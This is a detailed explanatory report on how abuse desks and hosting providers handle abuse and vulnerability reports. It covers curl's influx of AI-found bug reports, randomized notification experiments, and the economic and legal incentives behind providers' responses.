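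In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each issue takes hours to days of work, and that better reports take longer. AI tools are good at finding bugs but often misjudge whether a bug endangers anyone, and people running the same tools send in the same findings. Many people advised Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replied that the reports are typically accurate, though much too wordy, and that ignoring a real flaw because AI found it would leave users exposed.

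By late October, curl was receiving about ten vulnerability reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. It then changed how it sorts them, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Since 26 October, people have had to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where curl's developers work, and only high and critical ones stay private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had quickly proved to be below high severity. Outsiders can now help assess and fix the public flaws.

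On 5 November, curl received an automated email from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Curl had signed up for the reports by joining the company's free scanning programme (Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Each finding came with a file for reproducing the problem, and many had a suggested fix. Anthropic had rated 44 of them low and one medium. Nine days later, the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*). When another 25 arrived in early December, all rated low, the team postponed them until after a release planned for the following week (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*).

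An abuse desk can copy only some of this. It can't publish its minor cases, since a report may contain Ana's address and an accusation against an innocent customer. Its reports are also harder to check. Curl's maintainers can run the sample code to see whether the program fails, but a host can't rerun last Tuesday's password guessing. Without its own traffic records, it may struggle to tell a real log from one that an AI model invented.

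### Filtering without losing the serious cases

Using a filter to prioritize reports is much safer than using one to discard them. Two MAAWG members recommended picking out mail that comes from US government addresses or contains words such as "police" or "litigation". Anyone can type "police", but a desk misled by the word would only read an unimportant message early. If it deleted everything without such a word, it would miss a report from a victim who wrote "he says he will kill me".

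Giving trusted reporters priority requires a similar safeguard, because a desk could handle their trivial complaints before a stranger's emergency. M3AAWG's hosting guidance therefore gives them priority only over other reports of similar harm. A spam complaint from the operator of a major blocklist is still less urgent than a simultaneous traffic flood. Curl's safeguard is for reporters who can't judge how serious a flaw is. They can still submit it privately, and the team will tell them where it belongs.

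Web forms can lose serious cases before any sorting begins. In January 2022, Mike Hale was receiving a lot of abusive domain name system (DNS) traffic from Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's abuse address sent an automatic reply pointing to the web form, which required the address of a website that used Cloudflare. Hale's problem didn't involve a website, so he asked for help on NANOG's mailing list (Hale, 2022, *Cloudflare Abuse Contact*).

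## What experiments show about which reports get results

Cloudflare's web form had no place for Hale's complaint. Someone who can reach an abuse desk still has to decide how much evidence to include, whether to write to the hosting company or the website's owner, and whether to write again after a week of silence. Researchers have tested these choices by reporting some cases of a problem and not others, then checking which ones went away.

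Researchers need a comparison group of unreported cases because some problems end without a report. Owners reinstall hacked websites for their own reasons, criminals move on, and some infections vanish when somebody unplugs a machine. A cleanup rate of 60% among reported cases therefore means little without the rate among unreported ones. In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned cases to the two groups at random and warned the unreported group afterwards.

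### Malware on hacked websites

*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) describes an experiment from the autumn of 2011 on websites that people had reported to the anti-malware group StopBadware for spreading malware. The researchers sent a detailed description of the infection about some sites, a minimal report about others, and nothing about the rest. After one day, 32% of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 13% of those about which the researchers sent nothing. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Minimal reports worked roughly as well as no report. A second report from another source didn't help either.

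The groups were small, with 53 sites getting a detailed report and 45 getting none, according to *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016). By a rough calculation, the 17-point gap after 16 days could be due to chance, but the 19-point gap after one day probably isn't.

M3AAWG and other industry groups tell desks to consider who sent a report, so a report from a well-known organisation should get better results than one from a stranger. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 486 websites infected by Asprox, a network of hacked machines that spread malware and phishing. The researchers left 246 sites unreported, and for each of the other 240 they sent the same report to the hosting company and the site's owner from one of three senders: an unknown person with a Gmail address, Delft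 University of Technology, or StopBadware, which lent them an account.

The criminals changed their methods halfway through the experiment, so there are two sets of results. The percentages are the share of sites that were clean after 16 days.

| Sender | Sites, first wave | Clean | Sites, second wave | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No report | 17 | 35% | 229 | 26% |
| Unknown person | 23 | 70% | 57 | 49% |
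| University | 17 | 65% | 61 | 44% |
| StopBadware | 20 | 81% | 62 | 48% |

Reports clearly helped in both waves, whoever sent them. StopBadware did best in the first wave, but with about 20 sites per sender its lead could easily be chance, and that lead disappeared in the second. These results are encouraging for someone like Ana. The experiment couldn't test whether an established reputation helps, because all three addresses were new to the desks. A reporter who has sent accurate reports for years, or who knows someone at the desk, may do much better.

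Çetin and colleagues attribute the lower rates in the second wave to the malicious content being better hidden. Anyone who opened the malicious file directly saw an error message, and in most cases the harmful content appeared only to visitors who followed the full link from a phishing email. A desk that checked the site in the obvious way would have concluded that the report was wrong.

Of the 240 emails to site owners, 173 bounced, mostly because the domain had no abuse@ mailbox. Only one email to a hosting company bounced. The researchers had already dropped the few sites whose host listed no contact, but this bounce rate is still much better evidence about hosts' mailboxes than a scan of every domain. Since most owners never got the email, the hosting companies probably account for most of the effect.

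Few desks wrote back. The researchers received 78 automatic replies and 11 from people. Sites whose contacts replied personally were cleaned fastest, but 48% of the sites whose contacts never replied were also clean after 16 days. That is well above the rate for unreported sites in either wave, so a desk may have acted on a report even if it never replied.

In an earlier experiment, Canali and colleagues opened accounts at 22 hosting companies, set up weak websites there and hacked them themselves. Li and colleagues recount that only one company noticed and warned the researchers within 25 days. According to Çetin and colleagues, about half of the companies acted once the researchers reported the sites, usually by suspending them. The researchers also sent false reports, and three of the 22 companies suspended an account without any real evidence. Most companies evidently checked the false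 reports, but someone trying to get a rival's site suspended would not need many attempts to find one that didn't.

### Nearly 18,000 domains with clickbait PDFs

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to Ana's situation, because the researchers started from an IP address and wrote to the provider. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues, 2024) studies PDF files whose first page shows bait, such as a fake "I'm not a robot" box, that leads to phishing or malware when clicked. Attackers upload the files in bulk to other people's websites and link them to each other so that search engines rank them highly.

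On 1 December 2022, the researchers took 799,930 links to such files and split the domains hosting them into two groups of about 8,840. They looked up the contacts in the registry records, preferring abuse@ addresses, and reported the first group three times, at ten-day intervals. Each email explained the problem, gave a few example links and attached a list of the rest. After a month, 29.6% of the files on the reported domains were gone, compared with 6.1% on the others.

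The percentages count files, and one provider may host thousands. The number of files fell steeply in the first days, while the number of affected domains fell more gradually. Stivala and colleagues think a few providers with many files acted at once and a larger number with few files took longer. They also assigned domains rather than providers to the groups, so a provider with domains in both may have cleaned up the unreported ones too. If so, reports have a larger effect than the study measured.

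About 7% of the contacts deleted only the files named in the email's text and ignored the attachment. Falk and Kucherawy had warned ten years earlier that some desks see only the text. Another recipient answered all three reports by insisting that a PDF with a CAPTCHA-protected link isn't phishing, although the CAPTCHA was the bait.

The improvement didn't last, as new clickbait PDFs turned up on 97% of the reported websites, either because attackers uploaded more or because the first cleanup had missed some. Several providers replied that their customers were running outdated software, and in three cases the customer had apparently abandoned the site and couldn't be reached. Stivala's team had also asked providers to review the sites' software, but hosts said in later interviews that they tend to leave such weaknesses to their customers.

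### Direct notice to website owners

Google can often reach site owners whom a stranger can't. Li, Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, followed 760,935 website hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Google always gave some warning, so the study compares kinds of warning and has no unwarned group.

When Google only put a warning next to a hijacked site in its search results, 43.4% of the sites were clean by the end of the study. When browsers also blocked visitors and Google emailed the contact in the domain's registration record, 54.6% were. The rates were highest among owners who had signed up for Search Console, Google's tool for people who run websites, at 76.8% and 82.4% for the same two groups of hijackings. Many of these owners got a direct message with examples of the infected pages and tips for cleaning up. Half of the owners who eventually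 cleaned up after a search warning did so within 7 days if they got a direct message, compared with 18 days if they didn't.

People who sign up for such a tool may take better care of their sites. Li and colleagues could check this because Google sent no direct message about some hijackings of registered sites. Two weeks after a search warning, 24.5% of the registered sites whose owners got no message were clean, compared with 21.0% of unregistered sites. Owners' greater care therefore explains only a small part of the difference. The rest seems to come from sending a message with specific evidence to an address the owner had supplied beforehand.

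About 80% of owners who asked Google to lift the warning passed the check at the first attempt. But more than 12% of the sites were hijacked again within 30 days, which suggests that many owners had deleted the attacker's pages without closing the hole. Cleanup time also depended on the type of hijacking. Half of the sites where attackers put harmful pages in a single directory were clean within 27 days, but only 12% of those that secretly redirected visitors elsewhere were clean after 60 days, perhaps because the redirect didn't work when the owner looked.

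### Notices of a weakness

The reports discussed so far concerned harm in progress. In many other experiments, researchers warn people about weaknesses that may not have been exploited yet, such as out-of-date software. Reviewing earlier work in December 2025, Stivala and colleagues put the usual response and remediation rates for notices about website weaknesses at 20% to 30%, and they know of no channel that does reliably better.

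The range is a useful guide to what a mass mailing can achieve, but it can include fixes that would have happened without one. In 2014, Durumeric and colleagues warned operators whose servers had Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory. According to Çetin and colleagues, 39.5% of the warned operators fixed it, compared with 26.8% of those not yet warned, so the warning added about 13 percentage points. Kührer and colleagues warned response teams and manufacturers about time servers that attackers could use to magnify a flood of traffic. The number of vulnerable servers fell by 92% in three months, but without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of that drop the campaign caused.

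Some notices do much better than 30%. Maass and colleagues, who collected German website operators' addresses by hand, ran their campaign as an experiment with 1,359 operators whose sites exposed files that should have been private. Most of the files showed how the server was set up, and a few were copies of whole databases. The researchers sent emails to some operators and paper letters to others, and half of the messages of each kind also described how an attacker could use the files. A further 304 operators received no message for a month.

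In that month, 59% of the operators who got a letter fixed everything, compared with 40% of those who got an email and 4.3% of those who got neither. Five hundred letters cost about €400 and took five hours to print and put in envelopes. Better delivery explains only part of the difference, since letters still did slightly better among operators who showed that they had read the message. Maass and colleagues suggest that Germans trust letters more because they see less fraud by post than by email. Nine recipients looked up the researchers' phone number, which wasn't in the message, often to check that the message was genuine.

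The description of an attack was meant to motivate recipients, but it made almost no difference to the emails' success rate and lowered the letters' from 64% to 52%. The researchers have no firm explanation. Recipients may have mistaken the description for a scare tactic like those scammers use.

These results are probably near the upper limit, because the repair often only required deleting one file, German law requires site operators to publish a working postal address, and someone had looked up every contact by hand. In an earlier international study by Stock and colleagues, which sent letters only to operators who hadn't reacted to an automated message, more than a quarter of the letters came back undelivered.

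### What happens when the provider restricts the connection

In all these experiments, the recipient could ignore the message. Researchers at Delft worked with a European Internet provider that made ignoring it nearly impossible. When the provider learned that a customer's equipment was infected, it moved the customer's connection into a "walled garden", where nearly every web address led to a page explaining the problem. Customers could still reach 41 approved domains, including ones for cleaning tools, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people.

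Customers could leave the walled garden by filling in a form saying what steps they had taken, and the provider restored their connection at once without checking whether this was true. Those who returned too often lost this option for a while and had to ask the abuse desk to release them. The provider released everyone after 30 days.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested this on customers with Mirai, malware that takes over devices such as cameras and routers and uses them to attack others. They randomly assigned 40 customers to the walled garden, 40 to an email with the same information, and 43 to no notice for two weeks. They watched for Mirai's scans at decoy machines and unused IP addresses, and counted customers as still infected if signs of Mirai reappeared in the three weeks after the trial period.

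After 14 days, 92% of the customers in the walled garden were clean, compared with 77% of those who got only the email and 74% of those who got no notice. The median infection lasted 26 hours in the walled garden and 66 hours with no notice. The email made no measurable difference. The difference between the walled garden and no notice was statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain because, in a group of 40, the gap between 74% and 92% is about seven customers.

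Mirai doesn't survive a restart, so people can remove it by accident when they switch a camera off and on. In the group that got no notice, about 37% of infections disappeared within an hour, and 74% disappeared overall. The rate was also 74% among customers of the same provider's cheaper brand, who never got notices, and 58% among its business customers, who may restart equipment less often. Without a comparison group, a researcher could have credited the email with a 77% success rate.

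Customers removed infections without understanding much about them. Many ran antivirus software on their computer to cure an infection in a different device. Of 97 customers whom the provider had put in the walled garden before the trial, only 5% showed signs of Mirai again in the following five months. The researchers couldn't explain this low rate, because vulnerable devices in their laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes.

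The same provider also used spare places in the walled garden for customers whose devices weren't infected but were set up so that attackers could bounce traffic off them. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, followed 1,688 of these customers. Each week the provider worked through a list of them, filling the free places first, then emailing others until its staff could handle no more, and leaving the rest alone. The order of the list was random, so chance largely decided who got which treatment, though this wasn't a planned experiment. The problem went away for 87% of the customers who were only in the walled garden, 75% of those who only got email, and 53% of those who heard nothing.

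This time email seems to have worked. These figures may understate the effect, because almost 30% of the devices without a notice appeared in the scans only once, and the researchers had to count them as fixed. Some were probably laptops that visitors had taken home.

Two thirds of the customers in the walled garden released themselves, and 86% of those who did had fixed the problem, almost the same share as among customers whom staff had helped. A provider can apparently rely on the interruption itself without checking every repair. However, around 11% of the notified customers complained about the disruption, and 16% refused to change anything because they liked the way their device worked.

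The rate is lower for more stubborn infections. In *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018), 69% of 1,208 customers with malware were clean after their first time in the walled garden.

### Which features made a difference

The table includes only studies with an unreported group. The last two columns give the share of cases in which the problem went away.

| Problem | Type | Notice | Without notice | With notice |
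| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware on websites, 2011 | Abuse | Detailed report | 45% | 62% |
| Asprox, first wave | Abuse | Email to host and owner | 35% | 65–81% |
| Asprox, second wave | Abuse | Email to host and owner | 26% | 44–49% |
| Clickbait PDFs | Abuse | Email to provider | 6% | 30% |
| Mirai | Abuse | Email to customer | 74% | 77% |
| Mirai | Abuse | Walled garden | 74% | 92% |
| Heartbleed | Weakness | Email to operator | 27% | 40% |
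| Exposed files | Weakness | Email to operator | 4% | 40% |
| Exposed files | Weakness | Letter to operator | 4% | 59% |
| Misconfigured home devices | Weakness | Email to customer | 53% | 75% |
| Misconfigured home devices | Weakness | Walled garden | 53% | 87% |

The success rates in the last column don't show how much an email helped. An email about Mirai has nearly the highest rate among the emails but the smallest effect. Notices of weaknesses did no worse here than reports of abuse, but they went to people who could fix the weakness themselves. A hosting company that gets the same notice is likely to leave the fix to the customer.

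Specific evidence helped, and the strongest support for this is that Vasek and Moore's minimal reports achieved nothing. The letters with attack descriptions seem to contradict this, but their extra text described what an attacker might do, and even the plain letters said which files were exposed. A reporter should describe exactly what is wrong and where, and can probably leave out warnings about consequences.

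Reaching someone who can act also helped, as the direct messages from Google and the hand-collected German addresses show. The walled garden both notifies customers and restricts their Internet access, so its results can't separate the effect of reading the notice from the effect of wanting that access back.

Practical advice in abuse reports is popular, but the evidence that it improves cleanup is limited. Çetin and colleagues linked their Asprox reports to a page with cleaning instructions and conclude that it helped hosting companies, but only 13 companies opened it. Those companies had cleaned 54% of their sites after three days, against 29% for the others, but the difference over the full 16 days wasn't statistically significant. They may also have been more diligent to begin with. Among website owners, the page made no difference. The Mirai cleanup rate rose from 88% to 92% with clearer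 instructions in the walled garden, which could also be chance.

In Vasek and Moore's experiment, sending a second report didn't help, and in the study of misconfigured devices, further emails didn't make a repair more likely. The language of the notice also made little difference in Google's data, where sites in most languages recovered at similar rates.

Researchers disagree most about how much the sender matters. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues, 2021) mentions one study in which the sender had a considerable effect and several in which it had little. Some recipients of the German letters said they trusted the message because they knew the university. These findings could all be true if a familiar name reassures a shop owner who has never received such a letter but does not reassure an abuse desk that checks the evidence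 anyway.

Publicity may work where a private report doesn't. Tang and colleagues published rankings of the networks that sent the most spam, but withheld the results for a comparison group. Spam from the published group fell by 15.9%, according to Çetin and colleagues. Members of the Delft team also found that servers controlling the ZeuS botnet disappeared 2.8 times faster if they were on a public list. That comparison was not an experiment, and the listed servers may already have been easier to find and shut down.

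### Researchers are unusual reporters

The researchers who sent these reports were far more careful than most people who report abuse. Çetin's team checked that each site was still infected before reporting it. The clickbait researchers answered 124 requests for clarification or another copy of the attachment, and filled in web forms 25 times for providers that required them. Some reports also said that they were part of a study, and recipients may behave better when they know they are being watched.

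All these experiments were over by the end of 2022, well before curl's maintainers were struggling with false reports written by AI. Desks that have since received many such reports may trust a stranger's detailed log less than they did in 2014, so including detail may help a report less than it did then.

In two recent studies, Stivala's team interviewed staff at the companies, and Bijmans and colleagues read the internal records of a host with a reputation for abuse. Neither study tested different kinds of report. Weitong Li's experiment with abuse contacts may provide newer figures.

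## Why some providers act on reports and others ignore them

The hosting company earns a monthly fee from the pill spammer and nothing from Ana. Reading her report takes a trained employee's time, and acting on it may lose the company a customer. The company seems to lose nothing by ignoring it, because the spam lands in other people's inboxes. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone other than the person whose decision caused it.

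Some Internet providers say they act against abuse voluntarily, although the reasoning above implies that none would pay for an abuse desk. In 2007 a committee of the British House of Lords came close to that conclusion, writing that providers had no incentive to disconnect infected computers and a reason not to, since disconnected customers would ring the helpline. That year, van Eeten and Bauer interviewed 57 people in 41 interviews, most of them in the United States and the Netherlands, for *Economics of Malware* (2008), a working paper published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. All the Internet access providers they interviewed described substantial efforts against malware, although no law required them. Companies that agree to such an interview are probably better than average, and they were describing their own conduct, but they gave specific reasons, most of them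 financial.

### What neglect costs an Internet provider

Several companies named phone calls as their main security cost. One estimated that an incoming call cost €8 and a call to a customer cost €16. People with infected computers call their Internet provider whether or not the infection is the provider's responsibility. Abuse reports also cost money because someone has to investigate each one. One medium-sized company estimated that customer support for security problems and abuse handling together took 1% to 2% of its revenue.

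A provider can reduce the cost of handling reports by having less abuse on its network or by not answering them. Some choose not to answer, but that can be expensive. At one medium-sized provider, fraudsters opened more than a thousand email accounts and sent spam. Blocklists then listed the provider's outgoing mail servers, other companies refused its mail, and its call centre got 30,000 calls, which would cost €240,000 at €8 each.

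Afterwards the company changed how new customers open email accounts and spent millions on equipment to monitor its network. It also blocked port 25, which infected computers use to deliver spam directly to other companies' mail servers. Blocking the port cost nothing, but it had taken security staff years to get approval because the business units worried about inconveniencing customers. Gmail's and Yahoo's complaint-rate limits put similar pressure on companies that send bulk mail.

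These costs push providers to deal with the abuse that hurts them. Spyware that quietly collects passwords causes few calls and no listings, so it gets little attention. Most interviewees thought that reports covered only a small share of the infected machines on their networks, and one spoke of "the two percent rule". One large provider contacted about 50 customers a day and suspended those who didn't fix the problem. At another, a security officer estimated that quarantining everyone with an infection would affect tens of thousands of customers at any time, and said the business side would never accept the cost of their calls. Some providers don't advertise that they isolate infected customers because they fear putting off new ones.

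### What later measurements confirmed and changed

*The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from a spam trap that had received mail from about 138 million IP addresses between 2005 and 2008. Most of these addresses probably belonged to infected computers. The study matched them to 200 Internet providers in 40 countries. Fifty providers accounted for more than half of the addresses worldwide, so a few dozen abuse desks could make a large difference. Relative to their size, the worst providers had up to a thousand times as many infected machines as the best.

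The study also supported the suspicion that abuse desks dealt with only a fraction of the problem. A provider with more than four million customers had said it contacted about 1,000 of them a month. Even if only 1% of its customers had an infected machine, that would be more than 40,000 customers.

The largest providers sent more spam in total than small ones but slightly less per subscriber, contrary to the common belief that they got away with the most abuse because they were too big to block. Providers that earned less from each subscriber did not have more infections, so tight budgets, another commonly suspected cause, don't seem to explain neglect among companies that sell Internet access. The evidence on government action was mixed. Countries that had joined the London Action Plan, an international agreement against spam, had fewer infections in simple comparisons, but the result depended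 on how the researchers built their statistical model.

### Inside 24 hosting companies and web agencies

An Internet access provider can disconnect a customer's infected computer but doesn't own it. A hosting company owns the machine that holds a phishing page, so one might expect it to do more. Stivala and colleagues investigated why hosts rarely fix the website weaknesses that researchers report to them.

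The researchers used 150 Reddit discussions about hosting to draw up a list of 175 companies offering 716 services. They used software to group companies with similar services and recruited until they had covered every group. They found nine participants by contacting companies cold, nine through personal contacts and recommendations, and six through professional social networks. Twelve of the companies mainly sold shared hosting, where many websites share a server. Eight rented out virtual servers, which give each customer a separate portion of a machine, and four were web agencies. Nine of the companies had ten or fewer employees, and three had over 1,000.

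The interviews took place between August 2024 and June 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes. A computer scientist, a psychologist and a sociologist each labelled the themes in the first four transcripts, compared their labels and agreed on a common list for the rest. They stopped interviewing when no new themes came up. The researchers interviewed one person per company and did not check the answers against company records, so the study is a better guide to hosts' reasons than to how often they act.

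In large companies, a separate abuse department reads the abuse@ mailbox and usually decides without consulting anyone else. In small ones, a single employee may do everything. Few companies had a strict written procedure, so the response depended largely on who opened the report.

Providers gave prompt attention to reports from security companies that wrote to them regularly. Private individuals had more trouble getting attention, because some who call themselves security researchers send trivial findings or want money. Still, most participants said they judged a report by its evidence and checked the website themselves.

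Almost all of the hosts would remove phishing pages, malware or illegal content, and perhaps take the whole site offline. An abuse desk can see a phishing page and delete it without the customer's help. A security weakness is harder to deal with because fixing it means changing the customer's software. An update may break a heavily customised site, and the host could then be liable for the damage. An employee of one large host said that about 50 people in the business unit served hundreds of thousands of clients, and that working through each client's customisations would be "madness". Some hosts will make the change if the customer asks for it and signs a waiver. Under a contract without support, the host's obligation usually ends once it has told the customer about the weakness.

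Low fees also discourage hosts from acting on reports. A long conversation with one customer can cost a host more than that customer pays. A fraud analyst at a large host described a "bajillion" tickets a day, and hiring more staff would mean raising prices in a market where customers look for the cheapest offer. An employee at another company said it did no more than email the customer about a weakness that didn't threaten the servers, other customers or sensitive data, unless the customer was a premium client.

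There is reason to be wary of this explanation, because it is convenient for hosts and because revenue per subscriber was found to make no difference among Internet providers. But hosts and Internet providers do different work. An Internet provider can send the same instructions to thousands of people with the same infection, while a host would have to repair websites one at a time.

Hosts also suffer little when a customer's site is hacked. They separate customers from each other, and their monitoring mainly checks that the servers are running well, so a hacked site that uses a normal amount of computing power goes unnoticed. "Our infrastructure does not care about phishing," said the owner of a small company, who acted on abuse anyway out of a sense of responsibility to the rest of the Internet. Another host dealt with hacked sites without waiting for the customer because this was cheaper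 than taking the customer's calls. Two companies that mainly served large businesses or public bodies put much more work into security.

Neglect can even bring in money. One web agency withheld the latest updates to its own website software from existing customers, partly because each site was customised and partly to encourage them to buy a new version.

### Blocklists, and the case of A2B Internet

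A blocklist gives a provider a reason to care about other people's losses, but only if a listing stops enough of its customers' mail. Listing a single address has "exactly zero impact on the ISP", a security expert told van Eeten and Bauer, and the spammer soon moves to another infected machine. Listing a whole range of addresses, or the provider's outgoing mail servers, stops the mail of paying customers and usually gets a response. List operators rarely list a provider's entire network, and do so only when it refuses to act.

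In October 2011 Spamhaus, a non-profit that runs some of the best-known blocklists, listed all the addresses of A2B Internet, a Dutch company that connects data centres to the Internet. According to Virus Bulletin's *Dutch ISP sues Spamhaus for 'extortion'* (2011), Spamhaus had asked A2B to block the traffic of another provider, Cyberbunker, which it accused of spamming. A2B said the accusation rested on a single message and that it would block only the address that had sent it. About 24 hours after the listing, A2B gave in.

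Spamhaus said it had asked A2B in June to stop serving a Chinese-based host that it accused of protecting spammers and of selling counterfeit watches through spam. By its account, A2B refused and kept the host connected until the listing in October.

Erik Bais of A2B told a meeting of German network operators that the company had complained to the Dutch police and had dropped Cyberbunker only to get the listing removed (Bais, 2012). The listing changed A2B's behaviour within a day, but Cyberbunker and the accused spammer stayed online because Cyberbunker had other connections to the Internet.

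Bais complained in eWEEK Europe's *Dutch ISP Hits Spamhaus With Police Complaints* that Spamhaus should have listed only the offending address. A2B's other customers had done nothing wrong. A customer of the cloud company DigitalOcean described a similar problem in *spamhause has marked all digitalocean ip range*, a post on the company's forum. Spamhaus had listed one range of 4,096 addresses, not all of DigitalOcean's, but the range included the customer's address, so their emails bounced. Spamhaus wanted to discuss removal with DigitalOcean itself, whose support team hadn't replied after more than five hours.

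The critics also object that nobody supervises the people who run the lists, that some of them have a financial interest, and that it can be hard to correct a mistake without going to court. In *How does one deal with a mail server being blacklisted*, a thread on the forum of another host, Linode, users discussed UCEPROTECT, a list that blocks entire networks and charges for removal. One user called the fee a ransom, and Linode refuses to pay it.

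Defenders answer that gentler listings don't work, and the expert's remark about single addresses supports them. Dark Reading's *Who Supplies CyberBunker* argues that a provider that could disclaim responsibility for its customer's customer could avoid blame for any spammer by using an intermediary that existed only on paper. Mail administrators act as a check on a list, since it has only as much power as they give it. A participant in the Linode discussion thought a UCEPROTECT listing was probably not why anyone's mail was going to spam.

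This answers the objection about power better than the one about fairness. A mail administrator can stop using a bad list, but the DigitalOcean customer had no say in which lists other companies used. Customers can move to another host, and listings work because providers fear losing them, but moving is expensive for someone who did nothing wrong. Listing a few addresses first, and more only after a warning, would spare most of these customers but give the spammer more time.

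### Pressure from other operators, and from the law

Operators also put pressure on each other. All the Internet providers that van Eeten and Bauer interviewed relied on informal contacts among security staff at different companies. When one company is under attack, a phone call to the right person elsewhere can stop the attack quickly, but that person will expect the same help later. A company with good contacts may also get a chance to fix a problem before anyone adds it to a blocklist. If it does nothing, its peers can threaten to discard all traffic from its network.

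Ana can't get such contacts, but a firm that reports phishing for a living can. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* gives the company's own median removal time as 33 minutes. The figure is partly advertising, since Netcraft sells this service. Netcraft attributes the speed to direct links with providers and existing relationships.

Companies that ignore complaints from others may still have to listen to their own supplier. One interviewee's company sold Internet access to small hosts that kept their prices low by offering little support. Some of these hosts neglected their servers and were slow to answer reports, so other providers complained to the interviewee's company, which pressed the hosts to act. Operators can also refuse to exchange traffic directly with a rogue provider, which then has to pay someone else to carry it. Even disreputable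 providers sometimes respond to pressure. One interviewee noticed that a Ukrainian provider had suddenly begun answering reports, and suspected that blocklists were hurting its business.

The law also gives providers a reason to act on reports. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) explains that European Union rules and American copyright law protect a host from liability for its customers' material until the host learns of it, after which the host must remove the material promptly or risk losing the protection. Once a host receives a report, it can no longer claim it did not know, which encourages it to act without checking. In a Dutch test from 2004, researchers put a text that was long out of copyright on the servers of ten providers and sent each a false copyright complaint. Seven removed the text, taking between three hours and three days.

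European privacy law could also make providers depend on reports. Some providers interviewed in 2007 believed it barred them from closely monitoring their own networks but allowed them to investigate an address once someone had reported it.

Legal duties don't explain which material disappears fastest, however. Moore and Clayton measured how long several kinds of harmful website stayed online in 2007 and early 2008:

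| Type of website | Who tried to get it removed | Mean hours online | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing on free web hosting, known to the imitated company | The company | 4 | 0 |
| Phishing on free web hosting, missed by the company | Nobody on the company's behalf | 115 | 29 |
| Fake escrow services, which steal buyers' payments | Volunteers | 222 | 24.5 |
| Job offers that recruit people to launder stolen money | Mostly volunteers, as a low priority | 308 | 188 |
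| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 719 | 288 |
| Illegal pharmacies on a network of hijacked machines | Almost nobody | 1,371 | 1,405 |

A median of zero means that at least half of the sites were already gone when the researchers first looked. Phishing sites that the company missed may also have been better hidden, which would exaggerate the gap between the first two rows.

Child sexual abuse images are illegal nearly everywhere, yet they stayed online for a month on average. Part of the delay came from the route the reports took. The British hotline that supplied the data passed reports about foreign websites to the authorities or a partner hotline in the website's country. Within Britain, it wrote directly to the provider and expected removal within hours, or a couple of days at most. Banks contacted the host or website owner directly in any country, and kept asking. Moore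 and Clayton conclude that the motivation of whoever asks for removal matters more than the legal penalty. Persistence probably works because answering a bank's fifth message takes the host longer than deleting the page after the first.

Banks were less determined to act when criminals weren't impersonating them. Moore and Clayton found no bank trying to remove the job offers that helped criminals launder money stolen from bank customers. A bank that removed them would have paid the full cost and shared the benefit with its competitors.

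### AbuseHUB and the proposal to publish abuse figures

Clayton points out that cleaning up one infected home computer makes little difference to the Internet and that abuse desks rarely reply, so hardly anyone bothers to compile lists of infected machines and send them in.

In the Netherlands, nine Internet providers tried to solve this by collecting the reports themselves. They set up AbuseHUB with the national research network and the organisation that manages .nl domain names, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs paid part of the cost. AbuseHUB gathers data on infected machines from many sources, including a Spamhaus blocklist and the spam complaints that Microsoft and AOL pass on. It sends each member the data about that member's network, along with information on each source's reliability. Police or researchers who find a list of infected machines can send it to AbuseHUB instead of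 finding a contact at every provider.

The ministry commissioned Delft University of Technology to write *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016). The team counted infected addresses in data from several botnets and a spam trap, some of it going back to 2011. Dutch Internet providers ranked between 50th and 60th among 60 countries, with 60th the cleanest. They had ranked about as well before AbuseHUB began, and any acceleration in the cleanup had also started earlier, so the evidence that AbuseHUB sped it up was inconclusive.

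AbuseHUB members improved faster than non-members, whose share of infected Dutch addresses rose from about 20% in 2010 to 39% in the new data. This is only modest evidence that AbuseHUB helped, because the providers that joined may already have been more motivated, and the 2010 figure came from a study with fewer data sources.

Members also differed greatly, by a factor of ten in some of the data, even though they all received reports from AbuseHUB, so better reports evidently weren't enough. Some providers had been contacting customers only after two independent sources named them, although an infected machine typically has less than a 1% chance of appearing in two sources at once. The evaluators also thought at least ten times as many cleanups were needed. They suggested that a public body offer a free cleanup tool to reduce providers' support costs, which remained the main expense.

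The evaluators warned of free riders, providers that spend nothing on handling abuse but benefit when others clean up. They recommended that the ministry approach the most heavily infected non-members directly and work towards publishing abuse figures, so that good providers could stand out from careless ones. In the 2007 interviews, many Internet providers had said that consumers choose mainly on price and can hardly judge a provider's security. Published figures would help consumers judge security but wouldn't make them care about it. The figures might still embarrass providers into acting, as public spam rankings seem to have done in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

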